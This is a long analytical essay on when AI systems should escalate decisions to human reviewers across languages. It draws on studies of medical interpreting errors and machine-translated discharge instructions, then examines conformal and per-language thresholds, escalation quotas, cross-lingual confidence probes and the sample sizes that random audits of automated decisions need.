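Neither side saw any need for an interpreter. His mother believed she had explained, in English, that the hamburger had made him ill and that he had taken no alcohol or drugs. The doctors had heard a word that looks and sounds like an English one. The physical examination initially pointed to an overdose too, according to a passage by Price-Wise that Zhang (2017) quotes in *Intoxicado*. So the mistranslation was not the only cause, but a correct history might have made the doctors doubt the examination. One of the doctors present came from Bolivia, where people don't know the Cuban meaning, so even a Spanish-speaking colleague might not have caught the mistake. Content moderators who judge posts in another region's Arabic face the same problem.

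Accounts of the case disagree on important details. Flores writes that the girlfriend and her mother repeated the word to paramedics who spoke no Spanish, and that the correct diagnosis took more than 36 hours. Van Kempen's *Legal Risks of Ineffective Communication* (2007) says it took nearly three days and that nobody in the emergency department spoke Spanish. In a Michigan Public report (2014), a medical interpreter says that an interpreter mistranslated the word. If so, someone did call for help but the help was wrong, which would be a different failure from not calling. Price-Wise's version is probably the most reliable because she went back to the family, and the summary of her research mentions no interpreter.

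Van Kempen also describes a case in which the language barrier must have been obvious to the staff. A 13-year-old girl in the Phoenix area, Gricelda, had severe stomach pains. Her parents spoke only Spanish, the hospital staff spoke only English, and Gricelda, who usually translated for her parents, was too ill to do so. The hospital diagnosed gastritis anyway and sent her home. The next day a 14-year-old friend translated at a doctor's appointment, and Gricelda again went without treatment. By the time the hospital recognised a ruptured appendix, she had only hours to live.

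In Kansas, hospital staff did call interpreters, but for the wrong language. Doctors committed Rita Quintero to a psychiatric hospital after the authorities found her on the street, oddly dressed and able to say only a few words of Spanish. She stayed for 12 years, and the hospital occasionally brought in Spanish interpreters to explain her treatment. Quintero was a Tarahumara from Mexico whose language was Ramuri, and she was not mentally ill. A record of her care would have shown that the hospital had escalated the problem to interpreters, even though she could not understand them.

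### Untrained help is little better than none

In *Errors of Medical Interpretation and Their Potential Clinical Consequences*, Flores, Abreu and colleagues (2012) recorded 57 visits by Spanish-speaking families to the two largest children's emergency departments in Massachusetts. They counted 1,884 interpreting errors, about 33 per visit, and judged that 18% could have affected the child's care. *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes*, a literature review, also breaks errors down by type.

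| | Professional interpreter | Untrained interpreter | No interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 20 | 27 | 10 |
| Errors that could have affected care | 12% | 22% | 20% |
| Errors that left something out | 41.9% | 46.3% | 54.2% |
| Errors of "false fluency" | 13.6% | 31.6% | 35.9% |

By this measure, untrained interpreters, such as relatives, friends and hospital staff who speak some of the language, were no better than having no interpreter at all. "False fluency" means using a wrong word, or one that doesn't exist in the language, as if it were right. These errors most resemble a model's confident wrong answer, because the conversation carries on without a pause. They made up more than twice the share of all errors when no professional was interpreting.

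Professional interpreters with at least 100 hours of training made a median of 12 errors per visit, and 2% of their errors could have affected care. Those with less training made a median of 33 errors, and 12% could have affected care. Multiplying these figures gives roughly one potentially harmful error every four visits for the better-trained interpreters and four per visit for the others. Years of experience made no significant difference, possibly because interpreters can't learn from mistakes they never find out about, though the study didn't test this. The study included only 20 visits with professional interpreters, so the exact size of the training effect is uncertain.

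These figures reflect raters' judgments of potential harm, which vary widely. *The Effect of Language Barrier and Non-professional Interpreters*, a study in an emergency department, classed about half of all errors as important. It cites an earlier study by Flores and others that put the share at 63%, more than three times the 18% in the Massachusetts recordings. The comparison between kinds of interpreter within one study is more trustworthy than any of these percentages because the same standard applied to every interpreter.

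### Why doctors don't call

Doctors often fail to call an interpreter even when they know they should. For *Getting By*, Diamond, Schenker and colleagues (2008) interviewed 20 resident physicians (doctors in specialist training) at two urban teaching hospitals. According to a summary by UCSF (2009), the university of senior author Alicia Fernandez, the residents recognised that they underused interpreters. They relied instead on relatives, gestures or their own limited command of the patient's language, and called this "getting by". Fernandez said that underuse had become normal among residents.

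More experienced doctors seem to call interpreters less often. *Interpreter Use and Challenges in Primary Care* reports a survey of about 210 doctors. Of those with up to 10 years in practice, 86% regularly used professional interpreters, compared with 30% of those with more than 30 years. The difference remained after adjustment for other factors. Long practice may make doctors more confident that they can manage without an interpreter, but older doctors may also have trained when interpreters were harder to get, and some may have learned their patients' languages. Doctors in private practice were also less likely to use professional interpreters regularly (28%, compared with 64% at academic medical centres), and they relied more on relatives and staff.

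Making interpreters easier to reach can greatly increase their use, which suggests that doctors don't skip them only because they wrongly believe they have understood. *Strategies to Increase Professional Interpreting in Clinical Settings*, a systematic review, describes a hospital unit that put a telephone with two handsets and a one-touch interpreter line at the bedside, and trained staff to use it. Interpreter use rose from 1.7 to 7.9 times per admission, then settled at 5.9 after the programme ended. The average admission lasted five and a half days, so even 7.9 uses per admission meant only about one and a half interpreted conversations a day.

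This fits the simple rule for setting a threshold, under which easier reviews justify asking for help at smaller doubts. With an interpreter one button away, it makes sense to call even when a conversation is probably going well. But making calls easier doesn't help when a doctor has no doubt at all. A bedside telephone might have saved Gricelda, whose doctors knew there was a language barrier. It probably wouldn't have helped Ramirez unless the hospital had required its use with every Spanish-speaking family.

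Clinicians notice many failures. In a Swiss survey, *The migration-related language barrier and professional interpreter use in primary health care*, 78% of the 504 clinicians who answered the question said that in the past year a language barrier had kept them from giving appropriate care, and that an interpreter could have prevented this. About 62% said they had struggled to reach the right diagnosis because they couldn't get a full history. These figures leave out failures that clinicians didn't notice.

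Incident reports also miss cases where nobody recognised the need for an interpreter. *The Impact of Language Barriers on Patient Safety in Pennsylvania* (Sanchez, 2025) reviewed 336 safety reports from 2024 that involved a language barrier. Of these, 277 involved a problem with interpretation. In 158 of the 277, staff went without interpretation because no certified interpreter was available, so someone had recognised the need for one. Nepali accounted for 38 of the 158, many of them in two neighbouring counties, which suggests a local shortage of interpreters, like the shortage of reviewers on a small moderation team. But if a doctor misreads a word and never finds out, the hospital will not file a report about language. A company that studied only the cases its AI system escalated would similarly miss errors in the cases it didn't escalate.

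Doctors may fail to call an interpreter because it is inconvenient. This is less of a concern for AI, since software doesn't skip reviews out of inconvenience, although an operator short of reviewers may change the threshold for review, as Meta did in 2023. Unnoticed misunderstandings are a problem for AI too, because a threshold works only if the model's confidence drops when it misreads a message.

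### From potential harm to actual harm

Evidence on actual harm mostly points in the expected direction, but less clearly than the individual cases suggest. *Evidence Summary*, a short briefing on patients with limited English, draws partly on a pilot study of adverse events in US hospitals by Divi and others. It reports that safety events affecting these patients tend to be more severe than those affecting English speakers and are more often due to communication errors. But the comparison covers only recorded events, and if staff overlook minor mishaps more often when they can't talk to the patient, the events they do record will look worse on average.

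Hospitalised children whose parents had limited English were twice as likely as others to suffer harm from their medical care, according to a study in a US civil rights report cited by Becker's Hospital Review. But *Association Between Language Use and ICU Transfer and Serious Adverse Events* found no clear difference in harm among children whose condition had worsened enough for staff to call a rapid response team. Across 2,783 calls, serious adverse events followed 9% of those for families who used a language other than English and 7% of those for English speakers, a gap that could be due to chance. Survival was almost the same.

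The two findings are compatible. The second study starts after staff have recognised an emergency and sent for help, so it leaves out any harm from recognising it too late. It was also designed to detect a difference of about four points in adverse events, so it could easily have missed a real difference of two. After adjustment, it did find that children from families using other languages were about 10% more likely to move to intensive care. Doctors who can't get a full history may be more cautious, which would mean more needless escalation, or these children may have been sicker by the time the team arrived, which would mean late escalation. The data aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

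Malpractice claims document severe harm but provide little evidence of how common it is. In 2010, the National Health Law Program co-produced a study of 1,373 claims. According to a news report the program carries, investigators traced deaths, brain damage or other severe harm to inadequate interpreting in 35 of them. *Evidence Summary* appears to describe the same 35 claims, reporting that they made up 2.5% of one insurer's total over four years and cost more than $5 million.

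The 2.5% figure seems low, given that Flores put the share of US residents with limited English at 8.4% in 2006. Van Kempen points out that people who struggle with a hospital because of language usually struggle with the courts too, so they seldom sue. The low figure therefore isn't evidence that these patients are safer. An operator who uses complaints or appeals to judge how well an AI system works in different languages should expect the same bias.

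### Translated discharge instructions

Doctors now also use machine translation, especially for written instructions that patients take home. This translation is from English, whereas translate-first systems translate into it, and the doctor must decide whether to trust a result they can't read.

Khoong and others (2019) tested Google Translate on emergency department instructions. Most translations were accurate, but 2% of sentences in Spanish and 8% in Chinese contained errors that could have caused significant harm. If errors were independent, a ten-sentence note would have an 18% chance of at least one such error in Spanish (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and a 57% chance in Chinese (1 − 0.92¹⁰). Errors probably cluster in harder notes, which would lower both figures. Current language models are likely to make fewer such errors than Google Translate did then, but a hospital would still have to measure the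 rate in each language, because a low rate in Spanish is weak evidence of a low rate in Chinese.

### Which translations would a doctor hand over?

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, ran the medical experiment closest to AI escalation. They showed 65 physicians who knew no Chinese 28 sentences from six real discharge instructions, each with Google Translate's Chinese version. The physicians decided whether they would give each translation to a patient who read only Chinese or withhold it, which is the equivalent of escalating. They also rated their confidence in each decision from 1 to 5.

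All the physicians first judged the sentences without help, then judged them again with one of two aids, assigned at random. Thirty saw a quality estimate, a label from software that scores a translation without comparing it to a human one. The other 35 saw a back-translation, in which Google Translate had turned the Chinese back into English.

The quality estimate works much like a model's confidence. The software scored each translation between −1 and 1, and the team turned the scores into three labels. They labeled translations scoring above 0.101 as consistent in meaning with the English, those between 0.072 and 0.101 as keeping most of the meaning, and those below 0.072 as keeping only some of it. The team chose these thresholds using one bilingual doctor's ratings of 125 sentences from simulated consultations. Three bilingual doctors then judged the 28 test translations independently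 of the software.

| Label | Translations | Judged inadequate | Judged a moderate or greater clinical risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning consistent | 14 | 4 | 2 |
| Most of the meaning kept | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Only some of the meaning kept | 4 | 3 | 2 |

A hospital that automatically handed over every translation with the top label would have let through 4 of the 13 inadequate translations and withheld 5 of the 15 good ones. If it had also accepted the middle label, it would have let through 10 inadequate translations and withheld only one good one. Neither setting is safe, and several dangerous translations scored higher than good ones.

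To measure the physicians' decisions, the team used a score that rewards justified confidence:

score = average over sentences of ±(confidence ÷ 5), with plus for a right decision and minus for a wrong one

The score, multiplied by 100, runs from −100 (always wrong and fully confident) to 100 (always right and fully confident). Without help, the physicians scored not far above zero, which is unsurprising because they couldn't read the translations.

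| | Without help | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Quality estimate | 11.2 | 19.6 |
| Back-translation | 7.9 | 8.6 |

The quality estimate helped on this measure and back-translation did not, but only back-translation helped with dangerous mistranslations. The next table covers the six examples in the paper that the bilingual doctors rated as a moderate or greater risk.

| Subject of the sentence | Clinical risk | Withheld with back-translation | Withheld with quality estimate |
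|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of a fainting episode | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| Drinking enough fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Not drinking or driving on a painkiller | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
| Surgeons having drained a knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Epilepsy diagnosis and three drugs | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |

On average, 87% of physicians with a back-translation withheld these translations, compared with 46% of those with a quality estimate. The middle label, which meant that most of the meaning had survived, seems to have been especially misleading, since a medical instruction can keep most of its meaning and still lose the part that matters. Both high-risk translations carried this label, and 63% of physicians who saw it on the sentence about the knee would have given that translation to the patient. The life-threatening translation had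 the worst label, but one in five physicians with a quality estimate would still have given it to the patient.

A back-translation shows the physician what might be wrong. The Chinese version of the epilepsy sentence read something like "seizure of seizure" and garbled the instructions for one of the drugs. If the back-translation is just as odd, any doctor can see there is a problem. A label doesn't show what might be wrong, so the physician can only accept or reject it.

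But back-translation may also have made the physicians more suspicious of all the translations, good or bad. Anyone who withheld all 28 would have caught every dangerous one. The back-translation group did much better than the other group on bad translations but worse on good ones, and its overall score was barely higher. Back-translation can produce this pattern because the second translation can add mistakes that the Chinese text doesn't contain. (It can also repair mistakes and so hide them.) Some of the improvement may therefore resemble the effect of raising a threshold, which reduces missed escalations but adds needless ones. The paper doesn't separate this effect from a better ability to tell good translations from bad.

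Which aid is better depends on how common bad translations are. Mehandru and colleagues chose difficult sentences, and 13 of the 28 translations were inadequate. Most sentences in ordinary notes are translated correctly, so a doctor who distrusts too many of them would withhold far more good translations for each bad one. Getting no written instructions may also harm a patient.

The physicians trusted the quality estimate more, even though it let more of the dangerous errors through. Those who had used it later rated their confidence in using it at work at 2.6 out of 5, while those who had seen back-translations gave Google Translate 1.6. Both ratings were low, but a hospital that chose between the two aids by asking its doctors would probably pick the quality estimate.

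The experiment differs from a real escalation system in several ways. The physicians had nobody to send a doubtful translation to, so the experiment shows when they would have stopped but not whether a reviewer would have fixed the problem. They were told to assume that an interpreter had already gone through the instructions with the patient and to ignore legal consequences, including rules on having translations checked. This may have made them more lenient. The experiment also tested only one language and one translation system. For a language with less training data, both the translation and the quality estimate would probably be worse, and a physician unfamiliar with the script would have no way to tell.

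## Can thresholds be repaired language by language, and at what cost?

An operator with labelled examples in a language can usually bring errors close to a chosen level by fitting a separate threshold for that language. One or two hundred examples are enough if the level only has to hold on average, but an operator who wants to be sure of its own threshold may need 500 or more. Human review is the larger burden, because in languages the model handles poorly, a threshold that keeps errors down can send from 40% to more than 80% of cases to a person.

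### How a conformal threshold works

Conformal prediction is a way of choosing a threshold so that errors stay below a limit set in advance, whatever model produced the probabilities. The system returns a set of labels that probably contains the right one, and acts alone only when the set has a single label. Vangala and Vangala (2026), in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, used it to sort African-language news by topic. The method has four steps:

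1. Take n labelled examples that the model did not train on. Score each one as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right label, so a high score means the model thought the right label unlikely.
2. Choose an error limit, here 10%. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up.
3. For each new article, return every label with a probability of at least 1 minus that score. This is the cut-off.
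4. If exactly one label remains, use it. If several remain, or none, send the article to a person.

Suppose there are 19 labelled articles. Then k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th smallest score belongs to the article whose correct label got the second-lowest probability. That probability is the cut-off. If it is 0.25, the system will file an article under sport when sport gets 0.60 and politics, the next most likely topic, gets 0.20. An article with 0.45 for health and 0.35 for politics keeps both labels and goes to a person. Lowering the cut-off lets more labels into each set and so escalates more of these ambiguous articles, whereas lowering an ordinary confidence threshold escalates fewer.

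The 10% limit assumes that a new article comes from the same source as the 19. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order. The set leaves out the right label only when the new score takes one of the top two places, which happens 2 times in 20. The set therefore contains the right label in at least 90% of cases. This share is called set coverage, and it differs from coverage, the share of cases that the system handles alone. An article can get a wrong automatic label only when the set leaves out the right one, so at most 10% of all articles can get one.

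### What the repair costs for Somali

Vangala and Vangala trained two simple classifiers that run on an ordinary processor. One sorted news in 16 languages into seven topics, and the other sorted tweets in 12 languages by sentiment. They first set one cut-off using examples pooled from all the languages, then set a separate cut-off for each language.

With the pooled cut-off, set coverage on the news articles met the target overall, at 90.2%, but it was 77.5% in Somali, 83.7% in Tigrinya, 86.8% in Swahili and 96.4% in Nigerian Pidgin. The pooled cut-off mostly reflects the languages with the most examples and the most confident predictions, so it is too permissive for languages where the model is least confident. Using a separate cut-off for each language brought coverage to between 89.1% and 91.0% in every news language, without retraining the model.

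The published rates show what this means for 1,000 Somali articles:

| | Pooled cut-off | Somali cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to a person | 95 | 429 |
| Labelled automatically | 905 | 571 |
| Right automatic labels | 719 | 539 |
| Wrong automatic labels (missed escalations) | 186 | 32 |

Of the 334 additional reviews, 154 prevent missed escalations and 180 delay correct answers. That is about two reviews for each error avoided. An operator who considers a mistake as bad as ten reviews, as a confidence threshold of 0.9 implies, should readily accept that trade.

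The Somali cut-off is stricter than it needs to be to keep wrong automatic labels within the 10% limit. Only 3.2% of all Somali articles now get one. The method also counts it as a failure when a set of two or three labels leaves out the right one, even though a person will see that article. Yao and colleagues mention a related method, conformal risk control, that directly limits the share of wrong automatic decisions. It would probably escalate fewer Somali articles under the same 10% limit.

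Repairing the thresholds for other languages required much less escalation. The system had to escalate 26% of Tigrinya news and 17% of Swahili news, but under 5% of news in Amharic, Yoruba and chiShona. Across all languages, the escalation rate rose only from 6.6% to 10.1%.

Tweets were harder for the model, which got only 63% of them right. Separate cut-offs for each language escalated 85% of Amharic tweets and 35% of Igbo ones. The overall share of tweets sent to review fell by one percentage point, to 58%, because the pooled cut-off had been escalating too many tweets in languages such as Hausa and Igbo. Amharic needed almost no review for news but a great deal for tweets, so an operator can't budget reviewers for a language from its results on another task.

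A stronger model would escalate less. Vangala and Vangala argue that the difference between pooled and separate cut-offs would remain, because it comes from the calibration step. Calibration does cause the difference, but the choice of model clearly affects how large it is, because its size depends on how much a model's confidence and accuracy vary between languages.

### When the examples don't match the traffic

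The tweets also included Oromo and Tigrinya, for which the classifier had no training data. With the pooled cut-off, the system labelled 9% of Oromo tweets and 17% of Tigrinya tweets without escalating them. It was right on 34% and 38% of these, about the accuracy of guessing among three labels. With a separate cut-off for each language, it escalated 97% of Oromo tweets and 95% of Tigrinya tweets. For these languages, the operator mainly learns from the labelled examples that the model can't do the job.

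Separate cut-offs can also fail in a language that the model can handle. The symmetry argument holds only if new cases resemble the labelled ones, so Vangala and Vangala mixed the dataset's two official held-out portions and split them at random. When they instead set the cut-offs on one portion and tested on the other, overall set coverage on the tweets fell to 87.9%. Coverage fell to 79.8% for Moroccan Arabic and to 84.8% for both Algerian Arabic and Nigerian Pidgin, although each had its own cut-off.

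Both portions came from the same dataset and languages. An operator who fits a threshold on a public benchmark, or on messages from a year ago, could easily see an equally large shortfall. The system also has to identify the language of each message before it can apply the right threshold, and this identification is least reliable for dialects and mixed-language text.

### How many labels are enough?

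Vangala and Vangala conclude that 100 to 200 labelled examples per language are enough to repair a threshold, while Yao and colleagues found that even 300 were often too few. These results are compatible because the two teams tried to limit different kinds of error and required different degrees of certainty.

The conformal method limits wrong automatic labels as a share of all cases, while Yao and colleagues limit selective error, the share of automatic decisions that are wrong. The two measures are similar when the system decides nearly every case itself, but can differ widely when it escalates many. The sentiment classifier labeled about 15% of Amharic tweets without escalating them, so a limit of 10% of all tweets would allow up to 65% of its automatic labels to be wrong. In Oromo it labeled about 3%, so the limit would hold even if all of those labels were wrong. The abstract of *One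 Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* describes the guarantee as a limit on errors among the labels that the system assigns by itself, which is stronger than what the method provides.

The conformal guarantee also holds only on average across samples. With 20 labels per language, set coverage averaged 90.4% over 30 random samples, but an operator has only one sample. The standard deviation of coverage was about 6 points with 20 labels, 3 with 100 and 2 with 200. Roughly one operator in six with 100 labels would therefore get set coverage below 87% without knowing it. Very small samples also increased review, with 17.5% of news articles escalated at 20 labels compared with 10.9% when all available examples were used.

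To be more certain about a threshold, Yao and colleagues used a statistical test. The operator starts at a strict threshold of 0.99 and counts the errors among the labelled requests that clear it. If there would be at most a 10% chance of seeing so few errors with a true selective error of 5%, the threshold passes and the operator tries 0.98, then 0.97, and so on until one fails. The last threshold that passed is certified, meaning the procedure keeps selective error within 5% at least 90% of the time. If 0.99 fails, the system escalates everything.

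Certifying a threshold takes many labels even when the model makes no mistakes. If the true error rate above the threshold were 5%, the model would still get 44 answers in a row right with a probability of 0.95⁴⁴, or 10.5%, which is just over the 10% limit for certification. With 45 right answers, the probability is 9.9%, and the threshold passes. In an early trial with 83 labels per language, no language had more than 26 requests above a threshold of 0.99, so certification was impossible.

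The team then drew 200 larger random samples for each language from the main study of voice-assistant commands. The table shows how often the test certified a threshold.

| Labels per language | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 0% | 0.2% | 4% |
| 150 | 2% | 30% | 27% |
| 300 | 11% | 63% | 55% |
| 500 | 18% | 87% | 78% |

Certification succeeded more often in English than in the average other language. With 500 labels on Perplexity's model, it succeeded in every English sample but in only 12% of the Khmer ones. If all requests were escalated whenever certification failed, the system would handle 78% of English requests without human review, compared with 46% in the average other language. On gpt-6-luna, requiring certification reduced coverage even in English, from 59% at the fixed threshold of 0.9 to 24%.

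The outcome also depends on the value at which the test starts. When the team started at 1.00 instead of 0.99, the test certified nothing on the Microsoft and Perplexity products, because they never return a probability of exactly 1 and the test stops at its first failure.

Without certification, a threshold fitted to the 5% target misses it on new requests about half the time, because its result is about as likely to land slightly above the target as slightly below. More labels barely change this. On gpt-6-luna, the share of thresholds that missed the target fell from 62% with 83 labels to 49% with 500.

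More labels do make the misses smaller. Du and colleagues measured this by refitting their 95% thresholds on samples of different sizes:

| Labels used to fit the threshold | Accepted answers that were right, average of 13 languages | Tamil |
|---|---|---|
| None (English threshold) | 92.6% | 90.0% |
| 50 | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| 200 | 94.7% | 94.5% |
| 500 | 94.9% | 94.8% |

For most purposes, 200 labels are a sensible amount, because they bring the average within half a point of the target and going to 500 adds little. But an operator who has promised a regulator or a customer that errors will stay below 5% in every language needs a certified threshold, and for some products 500 labels are not enough to get one.

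As with Somali, the review costs more than the labels. At the English threshold, the open models handled about 800 of every 1,000 Tamil requests without review and got 80 wrong. At a threshold that restores 95% accuracy in Tamil, they handle about 600 and get 30 wrong. The operator pays for 200 more reviews to avoid 50 errors, or four reviews per error. The share handled without review falls to 62% in Swahili and 67% in Thai but stays at 80% in German.

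### Other uses for the same labels

An operator could use the labels to rescale the model's confidence. Du and colleagues did this separately for each language using temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number. Expected calibration error fell from 4.1% to 2.9% with 500 labels but didn't fall with 50. Reusing the English adjustment needs no new labels and helped most models a little, but it raised the error from 4.8% to 13.6% on the two models built on Qwen3.5. Rescaling can't recover the coverage that Tamil speakers lose.

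Training a new classifier needs more labels than fitting a threshold. In nine of ten regional languages in the Indonesian study by Fadli and colleagues, classifiers needed more than 500 labelled examples per language to match Jev, which used none. Further training of a large model takes thousands of labels, and in the tests by Du and colleagues, Tamil examples helped Qwen3.8 but not Gemma 4, which had lost much less accuracy in Tamil to begin with. A few hundred labels are therefore best used to fit the threshold. If the threshold then escalates 85% of cases, Vangala and Vangala recommend collecting training data rather than accepting more errors.

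An operator with almost no labels in a language might borrow some from related ones. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) arranges groups in a tree, from narrow to broad. Each group with at least 30 examples gets its own threshold if the data are good enough to certify one. The system tries the narrowest group's threshold first and falls back to broader groups if that threshold is missing or rejects the case.

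The groups in their tests were based on features such as question difficulty. On one exam benchmark, two of the three models never exceeded the error limit in 500 trials, but coverage was 22 to 37 points lower than with a single threshold. On a harder benchmark, those two models either declined every question or still exceeded the limit in some group.

If Somali has too few labels to set its own cut-off, a system might use one set for all Cushitic languages, or failing that, for all languages. But a limit on errors across a broad group limits only the group's average, and individual languages can have many more errors, as Somali did under the pooled cut-off. Languages with the fewest labels would rely on the fallback most and get the weakest protection from it.

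### Equal set coverage can make automation less equal

Yao and colleagues also applied the conformal method to gpt-6-luna's answers on 150 voice-assistant commands per language. With a single cut-off pooled across languages, 16 of the 51 languages fell short of 90% set coverage. When each language had its own cut-off, all 51 reached 90% on average, but the system could then handle hardly any Swahili or Javanese commands on its own.

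| Share of commands | Pooled cut-off | Separate cut-offs | Confidence threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handled alone, English | 53% | 56% | 60% |
| Handled alone, Swahili | 27% | 7% | 30% |
| Handled alone, Javanese | 22% | 5% | 24% |

English's lead over the lowest language grew from 30 to 51 points. With a separate threshold for each language, the system sent 61% of all Swahili commands to a person even though the model's top answer was right, compared with 39% at an ordinary threshold of 0.9. Swahili speakers gained almost nothing from the extra reviews, because the ordinary threshold had let through no Swahili errors in this small sample.

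The model's top answer was right on only about two-thirds of the Swahili commands. For a set to contain the right intent 90% of the time, it has to include intents to which the model gives a low probability, and with 59 to choose from, many of those are wrong. In the worst language, the sets averaged 21.5 intents, compared with 3 in English. An escalation system only has to determine whether the top answer is good enough to act on, and building such large sets is an inefficient way to do that.

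Rounding partly explains the size of the effect. gpt-6-luna outputs probabilities to two decimals, and most of the separate cut-offs were so low that any intent with a probability of 0.01 passed. With a different way of scoring the labels, English's lead grew only from 30 to 35 points.

Equal set coverage can also fail people who use the sets to make decisions. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) reports experiments on three datasets in which equalising coverage between groups made outcomes less fair. It suggests this happens because groups that are harder to classify need larger sets to reach the same coverage, and larger sets are less helpful. It recommends equalising the size of the sets, or how often they contain a single label. *Beyond Procedure* (2026) likewise argues that coverage is a property of an intermediate tool, and that fairness depends on the decisions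 made with it.

Equal single-label rates would give every language the same amount of automation. But if the model handles a language badly, an operator can equalize the rates only by accepting more errors in that language or automating less in the others. Separate conformal cut-offs are worth the trade-off where a pooled cut-off lets through many errors, as with Somali news, but they make needless escalation worse where that is the main problem.

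### Equal quotas equalise access, not accuracy

An operator can also set the share of cases to escalate in each language. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* by escalating questions from a small language model to a larger one of the same family, in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. They used three model families and three tests, and measured confidence as the difference in probability between the top two answers. They compared escalating the lowest-confidence half of all questions, pooled across the four languages, with escalating the lowest-confidence half in each language.

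Under the pooled policy, the gap between the most and least escalated languages ranged from 3 to 30 points. English was escalated least in five of the nine model-test combinations, with an average rate of 44%, compared with 53% for Bangla. Equal quotas removed these gaps and changed overall accuracy by at most 0.7 points.

| Accuracy after escalation, average of nine combinations | Pooled | Equal quotas |
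|---|---|---|
| English | 61.1% | 62.5% |
| Hindi | 51.9% | 51.6% |
| Bangla | 49.1% | 48.5% |
| Urdu | 47.9% | 47.6% |

The quotas did little harm overall, but they moved help from the languages with the most errors to the one with the fewest. The accuracy gap between English and Urdu grew from 13.2 to 14.9 points. Accuracy in the worst-served language fell in five of the nine combinations and rose in one. Hossen and colleagues say that equal allocation doesn't guarantee equal results, and describe English as the language most disadvantaged by the pooled policy. But English was also the most accurate language under that policy, so the policy was arguably a reasonable way to share out the larger model.

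A quota's value depends on whether low confidence identifies questions that escalation can fix. On the hardest test, which covers knowledge and reasoning, low confidence identified them little better than chance. The larger models still got more than 70% of that test's questions wrong, so escalation often replaced one wrong answer with another.

A quota that sends a fixed share of requests to human reviewers could keep a small language team's queue manageable, which a threshold alone can't do, but it doesn't limit errors. If an update made the model much worse in Urdu, the system would keep escalating the same share of Urdu requests, and the additional errors would reach users.

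### Can confidence transfer from a language with labels?

All of these repairs except quotas need labels in the target language. *Shared Doubt* (Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov, 2026) tried to avoid that need by training a confidence estimator in French and using it unchanged in five other languages. The estimator is a probe, much like Datta and colleagues' classifier, that reads the model's internal activity as it finishes an answer. It takes a weighted average over the model's layers, and it relied most on the middle ones, where languages seem to share representations.

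The table compares the probe's AUROC with that of the average token probability, which needs no training, for Qwen3 8B on two sets of open-ended questions.

| | Probe, general questions | Token probability, general questions | Probe, exam questions | Token probability, exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Russian | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Japanese | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

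In Spanish, which is close to French, the probe was at least as good as the token probability. In Japanese, it was much worse than the token probability on the general questions, where a probe trained on Japanese answers would have scored 0.87. Kyriakou and colleagues found that ranking generally got worse the less a language resembled the training language.

The probe's main advantage is calibration. Its expected calibration error on the general questions was 20% in Spanish and 16% in Russian and Japanese, compared with 56% to 62% for the token probability. But its calibration did not transfer reliably either. On the Russian exam questions, the probe's calibration error was 42% and the model got only 22% of the answers right, so the probe must have been badly overconfident. A threshold set on French answers would have accepted far too many Russian ones.

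All six languages have plenty of text for training models, and the team expects the probe to do worse in languages with less. Combining several training languages might help, but nobody has shown this yet for a language such as Somali or Javanese. An operator who borrowed the French probe would also need labelled answers in the new language to check whether it behaved as it did in Spanish or in Russian. The few hundred labels needed for that check would have been enough to fit an ordinary threshold.

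## How should oversight be designed if escalation cannot be trusted equally?

Oversight needs at least one check that does not depend on the model's confidence, because a system that escalates only low-confidence cases produces no evidence about its confident mistakes. Suppose two systems each receive 1,000 Tamil requests and escalate 500, of which reviewers correct 200. Among the 500 requests not escalated, one system made 5 errors and the other made 100. The review records look the same, so an operator couldn't tell from them which system made more errors.

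An operator can use labelled examples to test a threshold before launch, but models and customers' messages change afterwards. Complaints reveal some of the mistakes the system made with high confidence, though people who struggle with an organisation's language probably complain less, as with malpractice claims. The operator can also inspect a random sample of the cases the system handled alone, or send some cases to a person for reasons unrelated to the system's confidence.

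### How many cases does an audit need?

In a random audit, someone who reads the language checks cases that the system handled without human review. These cases must be chosen regardless of the system's confidence, because an auditor who looked only at answers just above the escalation threshold would never see the errors made at 0.99 confidence.

If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. An auditor who finds none can rule out, with 95% confidence, any error rate that would have produced such a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The limit is therefore

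highest plausible error rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3 ÷ n for all but the smallest samples.

| Cases checked, with no errors found | Error rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Suppose a company checks 1,000 cases, divided in proportion to each language's traffic. A language with 60% of the traffic gets 600 cases, enough to show an error rate below 0.5%, while one with 0.5% of the traffic gets five. If all five are right, the system could still be wrong in nearly half of its cases in that language. The same 1,000 checks could instead cover six languages with 150 cases each, but covering 50 languages that way would take 7,500 checks.

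Samples with no errors will be rare at the error rates researchers have measured. If the system is wrong in 3% of the cases it handles, the chance of finding no errors in 150 cases is only 1%. Even at a true error rate of 1%, the chance is 22%. A single error in 150 raises the upper limit on the true error rate from 2% to 3.1%, and the auditor would need about 236 cases with only one error to get back below 2%. Eight errors in 150 would put the true rate between about 3% and 10%, which is enough to show that the system has missed a 2% target but not whether it does worse in Tamil than in Swahili.

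The arithmetic also holds only if the auditor notices every error. If the auditor notices half of them, finding no errors in 150 cases shows only that the error rate is below 4%. If the auditor reads a machine translation and notices one error in ten, the limit rises to about 20%.

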